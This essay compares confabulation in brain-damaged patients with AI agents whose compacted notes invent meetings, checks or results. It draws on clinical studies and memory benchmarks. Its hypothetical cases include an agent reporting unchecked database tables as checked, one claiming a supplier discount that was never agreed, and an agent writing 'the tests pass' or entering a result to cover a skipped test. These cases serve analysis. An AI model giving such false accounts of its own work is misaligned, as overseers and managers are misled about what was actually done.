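# Confabulation after frontal brain damage and invented events in AI agents' notes

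## Confabulating patients and agents that keep their own notes

Confabulation is a symptom of some memory disorders. Patients who confabulate make false statements about their own past, present or future, or act on them, without meaning to deceive and without knowing that the statements are false. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in heavy drinkers in the late nineteenth century, and neurologists now see it mainly after damage to the frontal lobes of the brain. More recently, people have used the word for all kinds of false output from language models. It seems to fit some notes written by agents especially well. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. It may run for days and keep notes on what it has done, and these sometimes describe meetings, decisions or results that never happened.

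### A psychiatrist who left to see her patients

One much-described patient was a retired psychiatrist who was in a Geneva hospital for rehabilitation after an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery, had burst at the base of her brain. Armin Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, reports that she believed she was on the hospital's staff and repeatedly walked out of her therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. According to VICE's *What Happens When Your Brain Loses Its Grip on Reality*, she was at other times sure that she was giving a large formal reception that evening, and she once slapped her husband because the refrigerator was empty. *Memory and Reality* (2022), a review of Schnider's book on confabulation, begins with "Mrs. B", who is evidently the same woman. She complained of a ruptured vessel in her left leg, although the rupture was in her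 head, and recalled a visit from her mother and brother earlier that day that had not happened.

Her case meets every part of the definition of confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, define it as statements or actions that are unintentionally at odds with a person's history, background, and present and future situation. She was wrong about her past (the visit), her present (the job) and her future (the reception). The word "unintentionally" excludes lies, and she acted on what she said, somewhat to the detriment of her own treatment, which is better evidence of sincerity than any assurance she could have given. An older definition, which Schnider (2003) quotes, also requires clear consciousness, which excludes the ramblings of delirium.

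Her errors were partly true, since she had been a psychiatrist. Schnider found the same in nearly all such patients. A dentist kept leaving the hospital for his clinic, where he thought people were waiting, and a 58-year-old woman insisted that she had to feed her baby, although her child was over 30.

The stories tend to be believable because their ingredients are true. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte draw on, bizarre or fantastic confabulations made up less than 5% of the total. They describe a patient, MG, who told a radiologist why he was waiting for a brain scan. He said he had brought a friend to the neurology department that day, and the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story was coherent and MG told it in good faith. Only someone who knew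 what MG had done that day could have caught the mistake, and anyone who reads an agent's notes is in much the same position as the radiologist.

### Two ways to lose a memory

Much of what clinicians know about confabulation comes from two conditions with quite different causes.

Korsakoff syndrome is a lasting memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). It usually follows years of heavy drinking, but persistent vomiting in pregnancy or gut cancer can also deplete the body's thiamine. Wernicke's encephalopathy, an acute illness with confusion, an unsteady gait and abnormal eye movements, often comes first. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) reports that the damage typically includes shrinkage of the thalami, two relay stations deep in the brain, and of the mammillary bodies, two small lumps on its underside, often with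 some loss of frontal tissue. The syndrome is useful to researchers because it can severely impair memory while sparing other abilities. One of Kopelman's patients, a 47-year-old secretary, had an IQ of 115, the same as the estimate of her IQ before the illness based on her reading ability. Her memory index was below 50, on a scale where the average is 100.

Another of his patients, C, was 61 and drank a bottle of whisky a day. He entered hospital in the early 2000s and told the doctors that it was 1976 and that he was 42. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there two days. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, a job he had actually held 30 years earlier. In a structured interview about his own life, he scored 21 out of 21 for facts about his childhood and 0 out of 21 for recent facts. Some clinicians have concluded that old memories had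 taken the place of the missing recent ones, but others dispute this.

The other condition begins when the anterior communicating artery (ACoA) bursts. This short vessel beneath the frontal lobes joins the left and right anterior cerebral arteries. Some 30–40% of brain aneurysms arise there (Van Der Veken, Ovenden and colleagues, 2026, *Neurocognitive outcomes after treatment of unruptured anterior communicating artery aneurysms*). The artery and its fine branches supply the inner and lower parts of the frontal lobes and, just behind them, the basal forebrain. Cells in the basal forebrain send the chemical messenger acetylcholine to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. A rupture, or the operation to repair it, can block these branches, and the hippocampus may then be undamaged but short of input from the basal forebrain.

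Mugikura, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship between decreased cerebral blood flow and amnesia after microsurgery*, measured blood flow in ten patients with memory loss after ACoA surgery, eight of whom had had a rupture. The further blood flow had dropped in the right subcallosal gyrus, which is part of the basal forebrain, the lower the patient's general memory score (a rank correlation of −0.85). The sample was small, and the team included only patients whose memory score was at least 15 points below their IQ. The study therefore supports a link between this region and memory loss, but it can't be used to estimate how often a rupture leaves the intellect intact.

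The two conditions damage the same circuit. A bundle of fibres called the fornix runs from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies. Thiamine deficiency damages the mammillary bodies, while a blocked branch of the ACoA can destroy part of the fornix. *The Fornix May Play a Key Role in Korsakoff's Amnesia* classes six of ten patients with a stroke in that branch as having Korsakoff's amnesia, although thiamine deficiency did not cause it.

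The other reason to study these two conditions is that neither makes everyone confabulate. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) examined 29 patients with severe amnesia from various causes. Of the nine with ACoA damage, four confabulated and acted on their confabulations, and five did not. Of the three with Korsakoff syndrome, two did and one did not. Two of the ACoA patients were men of 63 with damage to the left orbitofrontal cortex. One acted on false beliefs and could answer only 8 of 20 questions about who and where he was, what day it was and why he was in hospital. The other answered 17 and had no such beliefs. However, Nahum's team saw the confused man 30 days after his injury and the oriented one after 60, and a label like "left orbitofrontal" covers a lot of variation. Amnesia alone clearly doesn't produce confabulation, so patients who confabulate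 must have some further impairment.

### Where the frontal damage lies

The orbitofrontal cortex is the underside of the frontal lobes, directly above the eye sockets. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is next to it, on the lower part of each lobe's inner surface, where the two halves of the brain face each other. The two regions overlap, and researchers do not always draw the border in the same place.

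Schnider places the critical damage in the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex or areas directly connected to it. Every patient he knows of who had a confined lesion and acted on confabulations had damage there. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which 81% of confabulating patients had damage somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, most commonly in the orbitofrontal and ventromedial parts. Dalla Barba and La Corte reject the idea of a single site, arguing that confabulation has followed lesions in more than 20 brain areas.

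This disagreement is partly about which cases to count. Schnider's claim covers only patients who act on their false beliefs, whereas the list of 20 areas includes every kind of confabulation. But that difference doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Dalla Barba and La Corte also report spontaneous cases with no orbitofrontal damage.

### Types of confabulation

In *Confabulation* (1972), the psychiatrist Berlyne listed "confabulation" among the terms that psychiatrists used widely and defined poorly. By then, clinicians had been sorting confabulations into types for seventy years.

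Karl Bonhoeffer made the basic division in 1901, between momentary and fantastic confabulations. Momentary confabulations, which he also called confabulations of embarrassment, are short false answers that a patient gives when a question exposes a memory lapse. Fantastic confabulations are elaborate tales that go far beyond what the patient would need to cover a lapse. Berlyne kept both categories and linked the momentary kind to real memories displaced in time. Nahum's team saw fantastic confabulations in a 34-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he talked about his missions as a spy, and he said that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden to kill him. The division is useful for describing what patients say, and it separates this man from C with his decades-old job. Its weakness is that it defines each type by both the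 content of the story and what prompted it, and the two don't always go together.

In 1987 Michael Kopelman, who later wrote the account of C, proposed classifying confabulations by their trigger alone. A provoked confabulation is a false memory produced in answer to a question or a memory test, while a spontaneous one comes without prompting. The distinction is meant to separate an ordinary weakness of memory from a disease. Psychiatric Times explains that normal remembering is partly reconstruction, which goes wrong when the stored trace is faint, for instance after a long delay. Healthy people also confabulate when pressed for details of a holiday they only half remember. Spontaneous confabulation is seen mainly after brain damage. The two types are hard to tell apart in practice because doctors learn what patients believe by asking them, and a patient may have already held a false belief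 before the question was asked.

Schnider considers what patients do as well as what they say. He diagnoses behaviourally spontaneous confabulation when a patient confabulates in conversation, acts on the false belief at least occasionally, and is disoriented. Ten of Nahum's 29 patients met all three criteria. Five of them kept trying to leave for work. One was arranging the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. The category is meant to identify patients who might share a cause, and behaviour is harder to misread than speech. But the criteria can miss people. The man with the helicopter spent most of his time in his room, often in bed, and did not qualify because nobody could tell whether his occasional attempts to leave were related to the spies.

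Nahum's data suggest that these types differ in kind, not only in severity, at least at the two extremes. The mildest type is an intrusion, a wrong word that slips in when someone recalls a list. One patient produced 20 intrusions, where healthy people typically produce one or none, but never acted on a false belief. A Korsakoff patient acted on false beliefs but produced no intrusions. If acting on false beliefs were only a more severe form of the same problem, that patient should have produced intrusions too. The evidence is less clear for false answers to questions, which fall between the two extremes. They went along with several different impairments, and Nahum and colleagues suspect that they have several causes.

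Nahum's team uses "simple provoked confabulation" only for the intrusions and calls false answers "momentary", while Kopelman's "provoked" covers both. Here, "provoked" has Kopelman's wider meaning.

### How an agent comes to depend on its notes

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In each call it receives text and produces more text, without changing its weights (the numbers fixed in training). An agent can therefore use its earlier steps only if the surrounding software puts them back into the text for the next call. The history of a long job can outgrow the context window, which is the maximum length of that text. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats this mismatch as the first problem that memory systems had to solve.

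The crudest solution is to drop the oldest text as new text comes in. Another is to store everything outside the model and fetch whatever looks relevant to the current step. The third, called compaction, is to have the model rewrite the history in shorter form, which can introduce invented events. In outline, when the history nears the limit, the software prompts the model to summarize the work so far, then starts a fresh context containing only the instructions, the summary and perhaps the last few steps. On a long job this may happen many times, so that late summaries are summaries of summaries. Many agents also keep a memory file, which they add to as they work and read at the start of the next session.

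Luo and colleagues write an agent's choice of action in a way that makes the dependence plain:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, picks it based on the standing instructions $\mathcal{I}$, the current observation $o_t$ (such as a new email or an error message) and $m_t$, whatever the agent has retrieved from memory. The formula has no separate term for what really happened at earlier steps. Earlier events can influence the action through $m_t$, or through traces they left in the world that the agent happens to look at, such as a message in a "sent" folder.

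In a hypothetical case, an agent has spent two days negotiating with a supplier. It has sent an email, received no reply, and drafted a plan to propose a call on Tuesday. When its context is compacted, the summary includes the line "Spoke with supplier Tuesday, agreed on 4% discount." The next context no longer contains the email or the plan. The false line appears in the same plain style as the true lines around it, and the agent drafts a contract.

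The agent is reading its notes, but the truth is still available in the execution record, which the software that runs an agent usually keeps automatically. It lists each action and its result in order. The survey calls this record the trajectory $\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle$, the full sequence of observations and actions. The model produces a note from $\tau$, and Luo and colleagues point out that the note, once stored, is independent of that sequence. Nothing ensures that the note and the record agree. In the supplier example, the execution record would contain one outgoing email and no call.

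Luo and colleagues note that raw trajectories contain hallucinations and faulty reasoning too, because the model writes much of their text. If an agent writes "the tests pass" without running any tests, a complete log will preserve that sentence. The trustworthy part is the record of which tools the agent called, with what inputs, and what they returned. That is still far more than a neurologist has. Mrs. B's doctors could ask her husband whether there was to be a reception, but no log of her week existed, whereas an agent's real history may be on the same disk as the false note.

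Some clinical types of confabulation apply to agents better than others. Kopelman's test, whether anybody asked, is awkward to apply to a system that produces text only when software calls it. A compaction summary is always written in response to a request, so its errors are closer to provoked confabulation than they look. Schnider's test is easier to apply, because one can check whether the agent acted on the false entry. The contract for the discount nobody offered would count.

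### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

The usual word for false output from a language model is "hallucination". In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and many people find the term a poor match for a system that composes text. Smith, Greaves and Panch argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that "confabulation" is the better metaphor because it refers to a plausible but mistaken account rather than a false perception. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the word the following year in its risk profile for generative AI, where it covers any false content that a system presents with confidence, such as a made-up court case or a wrong date for a battle.

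Farquhar and colleagues used the word much more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the same question may get a different answer on the next try for no good reason. They detect it by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. A model that consistently repeats a common misconception learned from its training data is not confabulating in their sense.

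Here "confabulation" has its clinical meaning, a false account of one's own history. For an agent, that history is what it has done, seen, decided or been told. This definition covers the call with the supplier but not the wrong date for the battle. The call would count even if the model produced the same line in every sample, a case Farquhar's definition would exclude. The clinical meaning also presupposes someone who believes the false account and does not intend to deceive, and neither is easy to establish for a language model. An agent that entered a test result to cover up a skipped test would be doing something closer to lying.

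When an agent's notes describe an event that never happened, does the error arise, persist and respond to correction as a patient's confabulation does? Where it differs, what would someone get wrong about the agent by relying on what is known about patients?

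## Missing memory and what fills the gap

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients make something up to cover a gap in their memory. Bonhoeffer's phrase "confabulations of embarrassment" implies that when a doctor asks where they were yesterday, patients invent an answer because it would be awkward to admit that they have none. In 1921 Arnold Pick suggested that the brain might instead fill the gap automatically, as it fills in the blind spot of the eye, so that the patient never notices anything missing. Nahum and colleagues treat both ideas as forms of the gap-filling hypothesis.

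Gap-filling is still used to explain confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with frontal damage who says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. The paper suggests that he fills the gaps in his memory with guesses that are plausible given what he still knows. Gap-filling also seems to fit language models, which can produce text about an event whether or not their context contains a record of it. But many clinicians reject it as an explanation of what patients do, and if they are right, the comparison with agents loses its most obvious basis.

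### Large gaps without confabulation

Patients with the largest memory gaps don't confabulate the most, though they should if patients confabulated to fill gaps. Complete destruction of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain abolishes memory for episodes, yet Dalla Barba and La Corte know of no documented case in which a patient with such damage confabulated.

Schnider found that some of his confabulating patients could store new information normally, at least on a simple test of spotting repeated pictures, and he concluded that they had no gap to fill. That conclusion is a little strong, since all of them failed ordinary memory tests, particularly after a delay. But they did better on the picture test than most of the amnesic patients who did not confabulate.

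The severity of memory loss does seem to matter for some confabulations. Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues (2017), in *Intrusions and provoked and spontaneous confabulations on memory tests in Korsakoff's syndrome*, asked caregivers at a Dutch clinic to rate the confabulations of 51 patients. Patients with worse memories produced more provoked confabulations, as did those who scored poorly on tests of planning and mental flexibility. Spontaneous confabulation was unrelated to either. Everyone in the study confabulated, so it can't explain why some patients never do, but it suggests that poor memory contributes more to false answers than to the beliefs patients volunteer.

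Embarrassment is also a doubtful explanation because patients must notice a lapse before it can embarrass them. Schnider's spontaneous confabulators often denied that their memory had failed. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes A.R., a 77-year-old woman seen in Pisa who had no idea that her memory was impaired. When she looked at pictures of foreign cities, she would start describing journeys she had never made.

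Another of their patients, A.G., knew very well that his memory was failing. He told his doctors that his wife had a lover and gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could spend time with the man. It is hard to see what embarrassment that story could have spared him. (The doctors considered calling it a delusion, but he seemed worried rather than jealous, and they settled on confabulation.)

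### The Confabulation Battery

To find out which gaps patients fill, researchers need to ask them many kinds of questions, including some that nobody could answer. Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery has 165 questions, 15 of each of 11 types.

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts about oneself | How many children do you have? |
| Episodes from one's own past | What did you have for dinner last night? |
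| Time and place | What year is it? |
| Word meanings | Definitions taken from an intelligence test |
| Recent public facts | Who is Osama bin Laden? |
| Public facts from 1940 to 1990 | What happened in Paris in May 1968? |
| History before 1900 | What happened in 1789? |
| The public future | What will be the next big medical breakthrough? |
| One's own future | What are you going to do tomorrow? |
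| Public facts that people would not know | What did Marilyn Monroe's father do? |
| Episodes that people would not remember | What did you do on 13 March 1985? |

The examiner scores each answer as correct, wrong, "I don't know" or a confabulation. For the last two types of question, "I don't know" is the correct answer. The examiner checks answers about episodes with the patient's relatives.

It is hard to tell a confabulation from an ordinary mistake. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) sets fixed limits for questions about time. A wrong year counts as a confabulation only if it is off by more than five years, and a wrong time of day only if it is off by more than four hours. For all other questions, raters decide whether the answer is far enough from the truth. The study's four raters agreed on every answer, although the team admits that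 the dividing line is arbitrary. Answers about the future can also count, as when a patient who was in hospital and in a wheelchair said he was going to work the next day.

The 13 patients in the study had various kinds of brain damage, and only one had Korsakoff syndrome. They produced 471 confabulations the first time they took the Battery, about 36 each, or 22% of all answers. A year later they produced 396, a difference that could be due to chance. Healthy people of the same age and education produced only a few. The patients confabulated most about episodes from their own past.

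Korsakoff patients show the same pattern. Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (*Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, 2008) asked 42 of them questions from several areas of memory. As a group, the patients confabulated more than healthy people, and again most often about their own lives. Kopelman also found this pattern in C, the whisky drinker who thought it was 1976.

None of this is evidence against gap-filling, because the patients also remember episodes worst. Dalla Barba's 13 patients gave fewer correct answers about episodes than about anything else. Patients might confabulate about episodes simply because their memory has the most gaps there.

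The Battery also detects only confabulations made in response to its questions. A.G. answered all 165 questions correctly while he was still confabulating spontaneously.

### Questions nobody could answer

The 30 "don't know" questions are a better test. Nobody is expected to remember 13 March 1985, so a patient who fills gaps indiscriminately should invent an answer, but patients mostly don't. All 19 patients who took a version of the Battery in Nahum's study confabulated at least once, but so rarely on the "don't know" questions that the team did not analyse those answers separately. Dalla Barba's 13 patients also did comparatively well on these questions, though they confabulated more on them than on word meanings or on questions about time and place. A.R. and A.G. both got full marks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because A.R. gave only five false answers on the entire Battery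 and A.G. gave none.

Schnider's group tested a different kind of gap by asking patients about things that do not exist, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Bleumont?" and "What is a watercove?" In Nahum's study, 25 patients answered 15 such questions, and 20 of them did not explain any of the invented items. Patients who acted on their confabulations explained an average of one item and the other amnesic patients 0.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

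However, some evidence from Korsakoff syndrome goes the other way. Van Damme and d'Ydewalle (2010) gave the Battery to a large group of long-term Korsakoff patients, who confabulated mainly about episodes and in answer to questions with unknown answers. C had a raised score on the unanswerable questions about episodes, as did AB, an earlier patient of Kopelman's. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba, 2009) presents the most extreme case, LM, as an exception. LM consistently gave an answer to that question and to others like it, such as what LM wore on the first day of summer in 1979.

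Some false answers to unanswerable questions are real memories placed at the wrong time. When C said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, he was recalling a real job from a different decade. But he also said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, which is very unlikely to have been a memory. The Psychologist reports that another patient, M.L., said that Baudelaire's sister was a "tailor". M.L. did fill gaps, but she confabulated just as often on easy questions, where a gap was less likely, as on hard ones. If she had been covering for a weak memory, she should have given more false answers to the hard questions.

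The usual claim that confabulating patients admit when they don't know something is therefore too general. It fits mixed groups of patients with brain damage fairly well, but Korsakoff patients much less well.

These questions are also a flawed test of the embarrassment theory. Nobody is embarrassed at not knowing what they did on some day in 1985, so a patient who invents answers only to save face would readily say "I don't know" to that question and then invent an answer about breakfast. The questions do count against Pick's automatic version, since a mechanism like the one that fills in the blind spot should work whether or not a healthy person would know the answer. The stronger evidence against embarrassment comes from patients like A.R., who did not know they had anything to hide.

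Nahum and colleagues did find some support for gap-filling in their own data. Among the 15 patients who took both tests, those who explained more non-existent things also gave more false answers to Dalla Barba's questions (a correlation of 0.69). The team concluded that a tendency to fill gaps lies behind some false answers. But the correlation depends heavily on the man who believed he was a spy, who had the highest score on both tests. The published scores give the same 0.69 with him included and about 0.30 without him, and a correlation of 0.30 among 14 patients could easily arise by chance.

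Schnider thinks gap-filling explains some of the false answers patients give to questions, and perhaps what they say and how readily they talk about it, but not the false beliefs they act on. This seems about right, since gap-filling explains the chauffeur well enough but not why Mrs. B kept walking out of her therapy sessions to see patients.

### Habits, old memories and wishes

Dalla Barba and colleagues sorted their confabulating patients' false answers by content. The largest group, 37%, were habits that the patient retold as single events. Another 19% were real events that the patient had moved to the wrong time or place. In 18%, the patient had mixed up related events or family members, and a further 18% were plausible stories with no recognisable source. Less than 2% of the answers were bizarre.

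Dalla Barba and La Corte explain the habits in terms of stable and unstable memory traces. An event that happens once leaves an unstable trace in the brain, while a repeated event leaves a stable one. Brain damage can destroy the unstable traces or make them impossible to retrieve. A patient who tries to remember yesterday evening then recalls the stable trace of many evenings and mistakes it for a memory of that one. For example, patients in hospital will say that they had dinner at home yesterday "as usual".

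A 2014 experiment by Mara Serra and colleagues supports this explanation. They showed patients some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as if they had appeared only once, while amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this mistake. The patients who made it most often also retold more habits on the Battery. This is good evidence that the two are related, but it doesn't show which brain process is responsible. Burgess and McNeil described a patient with the same tendency in 1999 and attributed it to a weakness in executive control, the planning and checking of one's own thinking.

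The sources of a confabulation's content are not always easy to tell apart. CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome, told a doctor that her illness had begun with a bad sore throat. She said she couldn't swallow, so she couldn't go to school, and her mother called the doctor. She may have been describing one real illness from some sixty years earlier, or what generally happened when she was ill as a child. Dalla Barba and La Corte compare her answer with that of a 33-year-old woman, who accurately described the start of her meningitis as a strong headache, vomiting and trouble keeping her eyes open. Without the patients' ages, nobody could tell which one was confabulating.

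Real memories from the wrong time are easier to recognise when somebody knows the patient's history. C said that he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster and that he had taken his girlfriend to his parents' house for Christmas. Both events had happened long before, and he and his wife had been apart for years by the time he spoke to Kopelman's team. When asked who was president of the United States, he answered "that jolly joker, Carter".

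Patients also tend to return to the same material. When Dalla Barba's 13 patients took the Battery again, they confabulated on the same question 45% of the time, and 73% of those confabulations had the same type of content. CA had been more consistent, at 91% and 78%. A patient improvising to get through an awkward moment would have less reason to repeat the same kind of story a year later.

MG told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to hospital. Neither a habit nor a displaced memory obviously explains this, since there is no evidence that he had ever taken a friend to a neurology department. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits the situation, the brain may produce the best available explanation of it. MG was waiting for a brain scan, presumably with little idea of how he had got there, and a friend's appointment would explain why he was there.

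This suggestion brings back much of the gap-filling account they reject, because a plausible explanation that replaces a missing memory still fills a gap, even if the person isn't trying to avoid embarrassment. Stories with no recognisable source made up almost a fifth of the false answers in Dalla Barba's own study. The disagreement seems to be mostly about motive and how much confabulation gap-filling explains.

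Wishes are the other proposed source. Conway and Tacchi suggested in 1996 that patients confabulate partly to improve on their situation, and Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues later developed the idea. The main evidence is that confabulations are often pleasant in tone. But pleasant confabulations often also match the patient's habits, which makes the two sources hard to tell apart. Schnider's dentist, who kept leaving hospital to treat people at his clinic, may have wished that he were well and needed there, but he had also spent much of his working life going there.

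Unpleasant confabulations are more informative, and there are many of them. One of Nahum's patients was arranging the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both alive. A.G. believed that his wife was drugging him. Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman concluded in 2010 that confabulations are emotionally charged "but not always for the best". These cases rule out wishes as a general explanation, but they are consistent with Dalla Barba and La Corte's view that wishes shape some confabulations. A.G.'s story may have been a distorted version of something real, as his wife filed for divorce shortly after his symptoms began.

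### Asking an agent about history it does not have

Gaps in an agent's memory have more ordinary causes, such as dropped text, an incomplete summary, a failed search of the memory file or a note the agent never wrote. The model may still be asked about the missing period, and scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages it to guess.

Some memory benchmarks contain a counterpart to Dalla Barba's "don't know" questions. LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues released in 2024, has 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Thirty of them concern something the user never mentioned. If a user had talked only about her cat, a question might ask for her hamster's name. The correct response is to say that the history doesn't contain the answer. These questions are closer to "Who is Princess Lolita?" than to the one about 13 March 1985, because they assume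 something false.

Thirty is a small number. If a model correctly abstains on 80% of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.07$$

so the true rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. A difference of five points between two models on these questions means very little. The abstention score is also useless without the score on the answerable questions, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would get full marks for abstaining. The Battery has the same safeguard, in that a patient who said "I don't know" to everything would fail the questions about age and address.

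HaluMem, a late-2025 benchmark by Ding Chen and colleagues, is designed to locate where false content enters memory systems, the software and models that turn conversations into stored entries. It separately scores how well a system extracts entries from a conversation, updates old entries when new information comes in, and answers questions from what it has stored. Chen and colleagues found that the systems tended to generate and accumulate false content during extraction and updating, and that these errors then carried over into the answers.

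When a patient gives a false answer, clinicians have to infer from the answer whether the patient stored the event badly, retrieved the wrong memory or invented something on the spot. With an agent, researchers can open the memory file. If the false event is already there, the gap was filled before anyone asked the question, and to answer "I don't know" the agent would have had to treat its own notes as unreliable.

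Neither benchmark asks an agent to account for its own working days.

### The missing Wednesday

In an invented example of such a test, an agent is moving a company's eight tables of customer records to a new database. According to its notes, on Monday it copied tables 1 and 2, ran the checks and sent the daily report. It did the same with tables 3 and 4 on Tuesday, and with tables 7 and 8 on Thursday. There is no note for Wednesday. The execution record, which the agent does not consult, shows that the agent's server was down all day. An engineer copied tables 5 and 6 by hand without checking them. On Friday the manager asks the agent to summarise the week.

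| Version of the summary | Entry for Wednesday | Nearest clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | None | An amnesic patient who leaves the day out |
| Marked gap | "No notes for Wednesday." | A correct "I don't know" |
| Routine day | "Copied tables 5 and 6, ran the checks, sent the daily report." | A habit retold as a single event |
| Bizarre day | "Attended the opening of the new data centre with the minister." | Fantastic confabulation |

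The bizarre account of Wednesday is the least dangerous of the false versions, because the manager would notice it at once and might then doubt the rest of the summary. The routine account is much worse. It looks exactly like the entries around it, and part of it is true, since somebody did copy tables 5 and 6. But nobody checked the tables, and the manager now believes that the agent did.

The routine version is tempting because the other three days all follow the same pattern, which is the nearest thing the agent has to a habit. It also accounts for the two tables missing from the notes, which the agent would have copied on the missing day. Like MG's friend, this is a sensible explanation of the present situation that happens to be false. The agent confabulates by presenting this guess as a record. The guess would do no harm if the agent labelled it as an inference, for example by writing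 "No notes for Wednesday; tables 5 and 6 were probably copied then."

The omission contains no false statement, so it is not a confabulation. It can still mislead, because a manager who reads about three days of steady progress may well assume a fourth. The omission also doesn't show what the agent would do if the manager asked directly about Wednesday.

Other false entries for Wednesday would match other types of clinical confabulation. If a check had failed on Thursday and the summary dated the failure to Wednesday, the entry would describe a real event on the wrong day. "Finished the remaining checks ahead of schedule" would look like a wishful confabulation, but that label could mislead, because a model could write the sentence without any wish. Work reports in its training data probably describe success more often than a day on which nothing happened, and that alone could make such a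 sentence more likely.

An experiment based on the Battery's design could ask the agent about Tuesday, for which it has notes; Wednesday, for which it should have notes but doesn't; and a day before the job began. An agent that fills any gap would invent something for both days without notes. If it invented something only for Wednesday, the cause would more specifically be an expectation that there was work to report. The "don't know" questions cannot distinguish these causes in patients, because they cover only things that nobody would expect to remember.

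The experimenter should also vary the wording of the request, because an agent can answer "Summarise your notes" without mentioning Wednesday but can hardly leave it out when told to "write one line for each day". The experimenter could also run the same agent on the same notes a hundred times and count the inventions, which no clinician can do with a patient. The agent might well invent the same routine Wednesday in nearly the same words each time, since it fits the pattern in the notes, and Farquhar's sampling method would then miss it.

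Only a patient's family may be able to tell that a day is missing from the patient's account. The dates in the agent's notes skip from Tuesday to Thursday, so a short program could find the gap and flag it in the request before the model writes anything.

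## The failed check on retrieved memories

Healthy people also remember the wrong thing at first. Someone trying to recall last Tuesday's dinner may think of what they usually eat on Tuesdays, or a meal from the week before, but they normally notice the mistake before they say anything. Habits and displaced memories therefore can't explain confabulation on their own, and patients who confabulate must also be failing to reject these mistaken memories.

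Morris Moscovitch, a neuropsychologist in Toronto, proposed in 1989 that the fault lies in how these patients search their memories and check what they find. He developed the idea in a 1995 chapter, *Confabulation*. One of his patients was HW, evidently the "Henry" who thought he had been married for four months. HW had widespread damage to both frontal lobes after surgery for a haemorrhage near the ACoA. His temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, looked intact on a scan. In one interview he said he didn't remember his wedding particularly well, but in others he described it in some detail, so he evidently still had the memory but couldn't always retrieve it.

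Moscovitch also had a more general reason to blame retrieval. Patients confabulate about events from long before their injury, and they stored their memories of those events while their brains were healthy.

### From a question to an answer

A specific cue can revive a stored memory at once and without effort, as when a photograph brings back a holiday. Moscovitch calls this associative retrieval. Strategic retrieval needs a deliberate search and then a check of the results. Most people can answer "Where is Paris?" by association, but "When were you last in Paris?" usually takes a search, because memories don't come with dates and people have to work them out from landmarks such as a change of job.

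Asaf Gilboa and Moscovitch refined the account in a 2002 review by dividing the check into a fast, intuitive stage and a slower, deliberate one. Suppose someone asks a woman who came to her fortieth birthday party. She works out that she turned 40 in 2015, when she lived in Leeds, which gives her more specific cues, such as her old flat and the friends she had then. One of these cues matches a stored trace, and she recalls a scene of her brother opening a bottle in a crowded kitchen. Almost at once, the scene feels right or wrong as an answer to the question. If she has any doubt, she examines it. She realizes that her brother was in Canada that year, so the scene must be from another party, and she searches again. She answers once a scene passes the check.

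| Stage | Proposed brain region | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a search | Upper outer surface of the frontal lobes (dorsolateral prefrontal cortex) | Few memories come without prompting |
| Specifying cues | Lower outer surface of the frontal lobes (ventrolateral prefrontal cortex) | Vague cues bring back nothing, or the wrong event |
| Cue meets stored trace | Hippocampus and nearby temporal cortex | Amnesia |
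| Feeling of rightness | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | False memories feel correct |
| Deliberate evaluation | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Doubts arise but the person can't resolve them |
| Response | Frontal lobes, with no agreed site | The person can't hold back an answer |

When a memory search fails, the patient usually says little or nothing. Moscovitch found that even patients who confabulate most often fail questions this way. To confabulate, a patient has to retrieve something wrong and accept it as correct.

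On this account, confabulation comes mostly from a failure of the feeling of rightness, the fast sense that a retrieved memory is correct. People have this feeling before they can give reasons for it. It resembles the better-studied feeling of knowing, in which a person can't produce an answer but is sure they would recognise it. Asher Koriat's experiments, which Moscovitch cites, showed that the feeling of knowing depends on how much partial information comes to mind, whether or not that information is correct. If the feeling of rightness works similarly, a detailed false memory could feel as right as a true one even to a healthy person.

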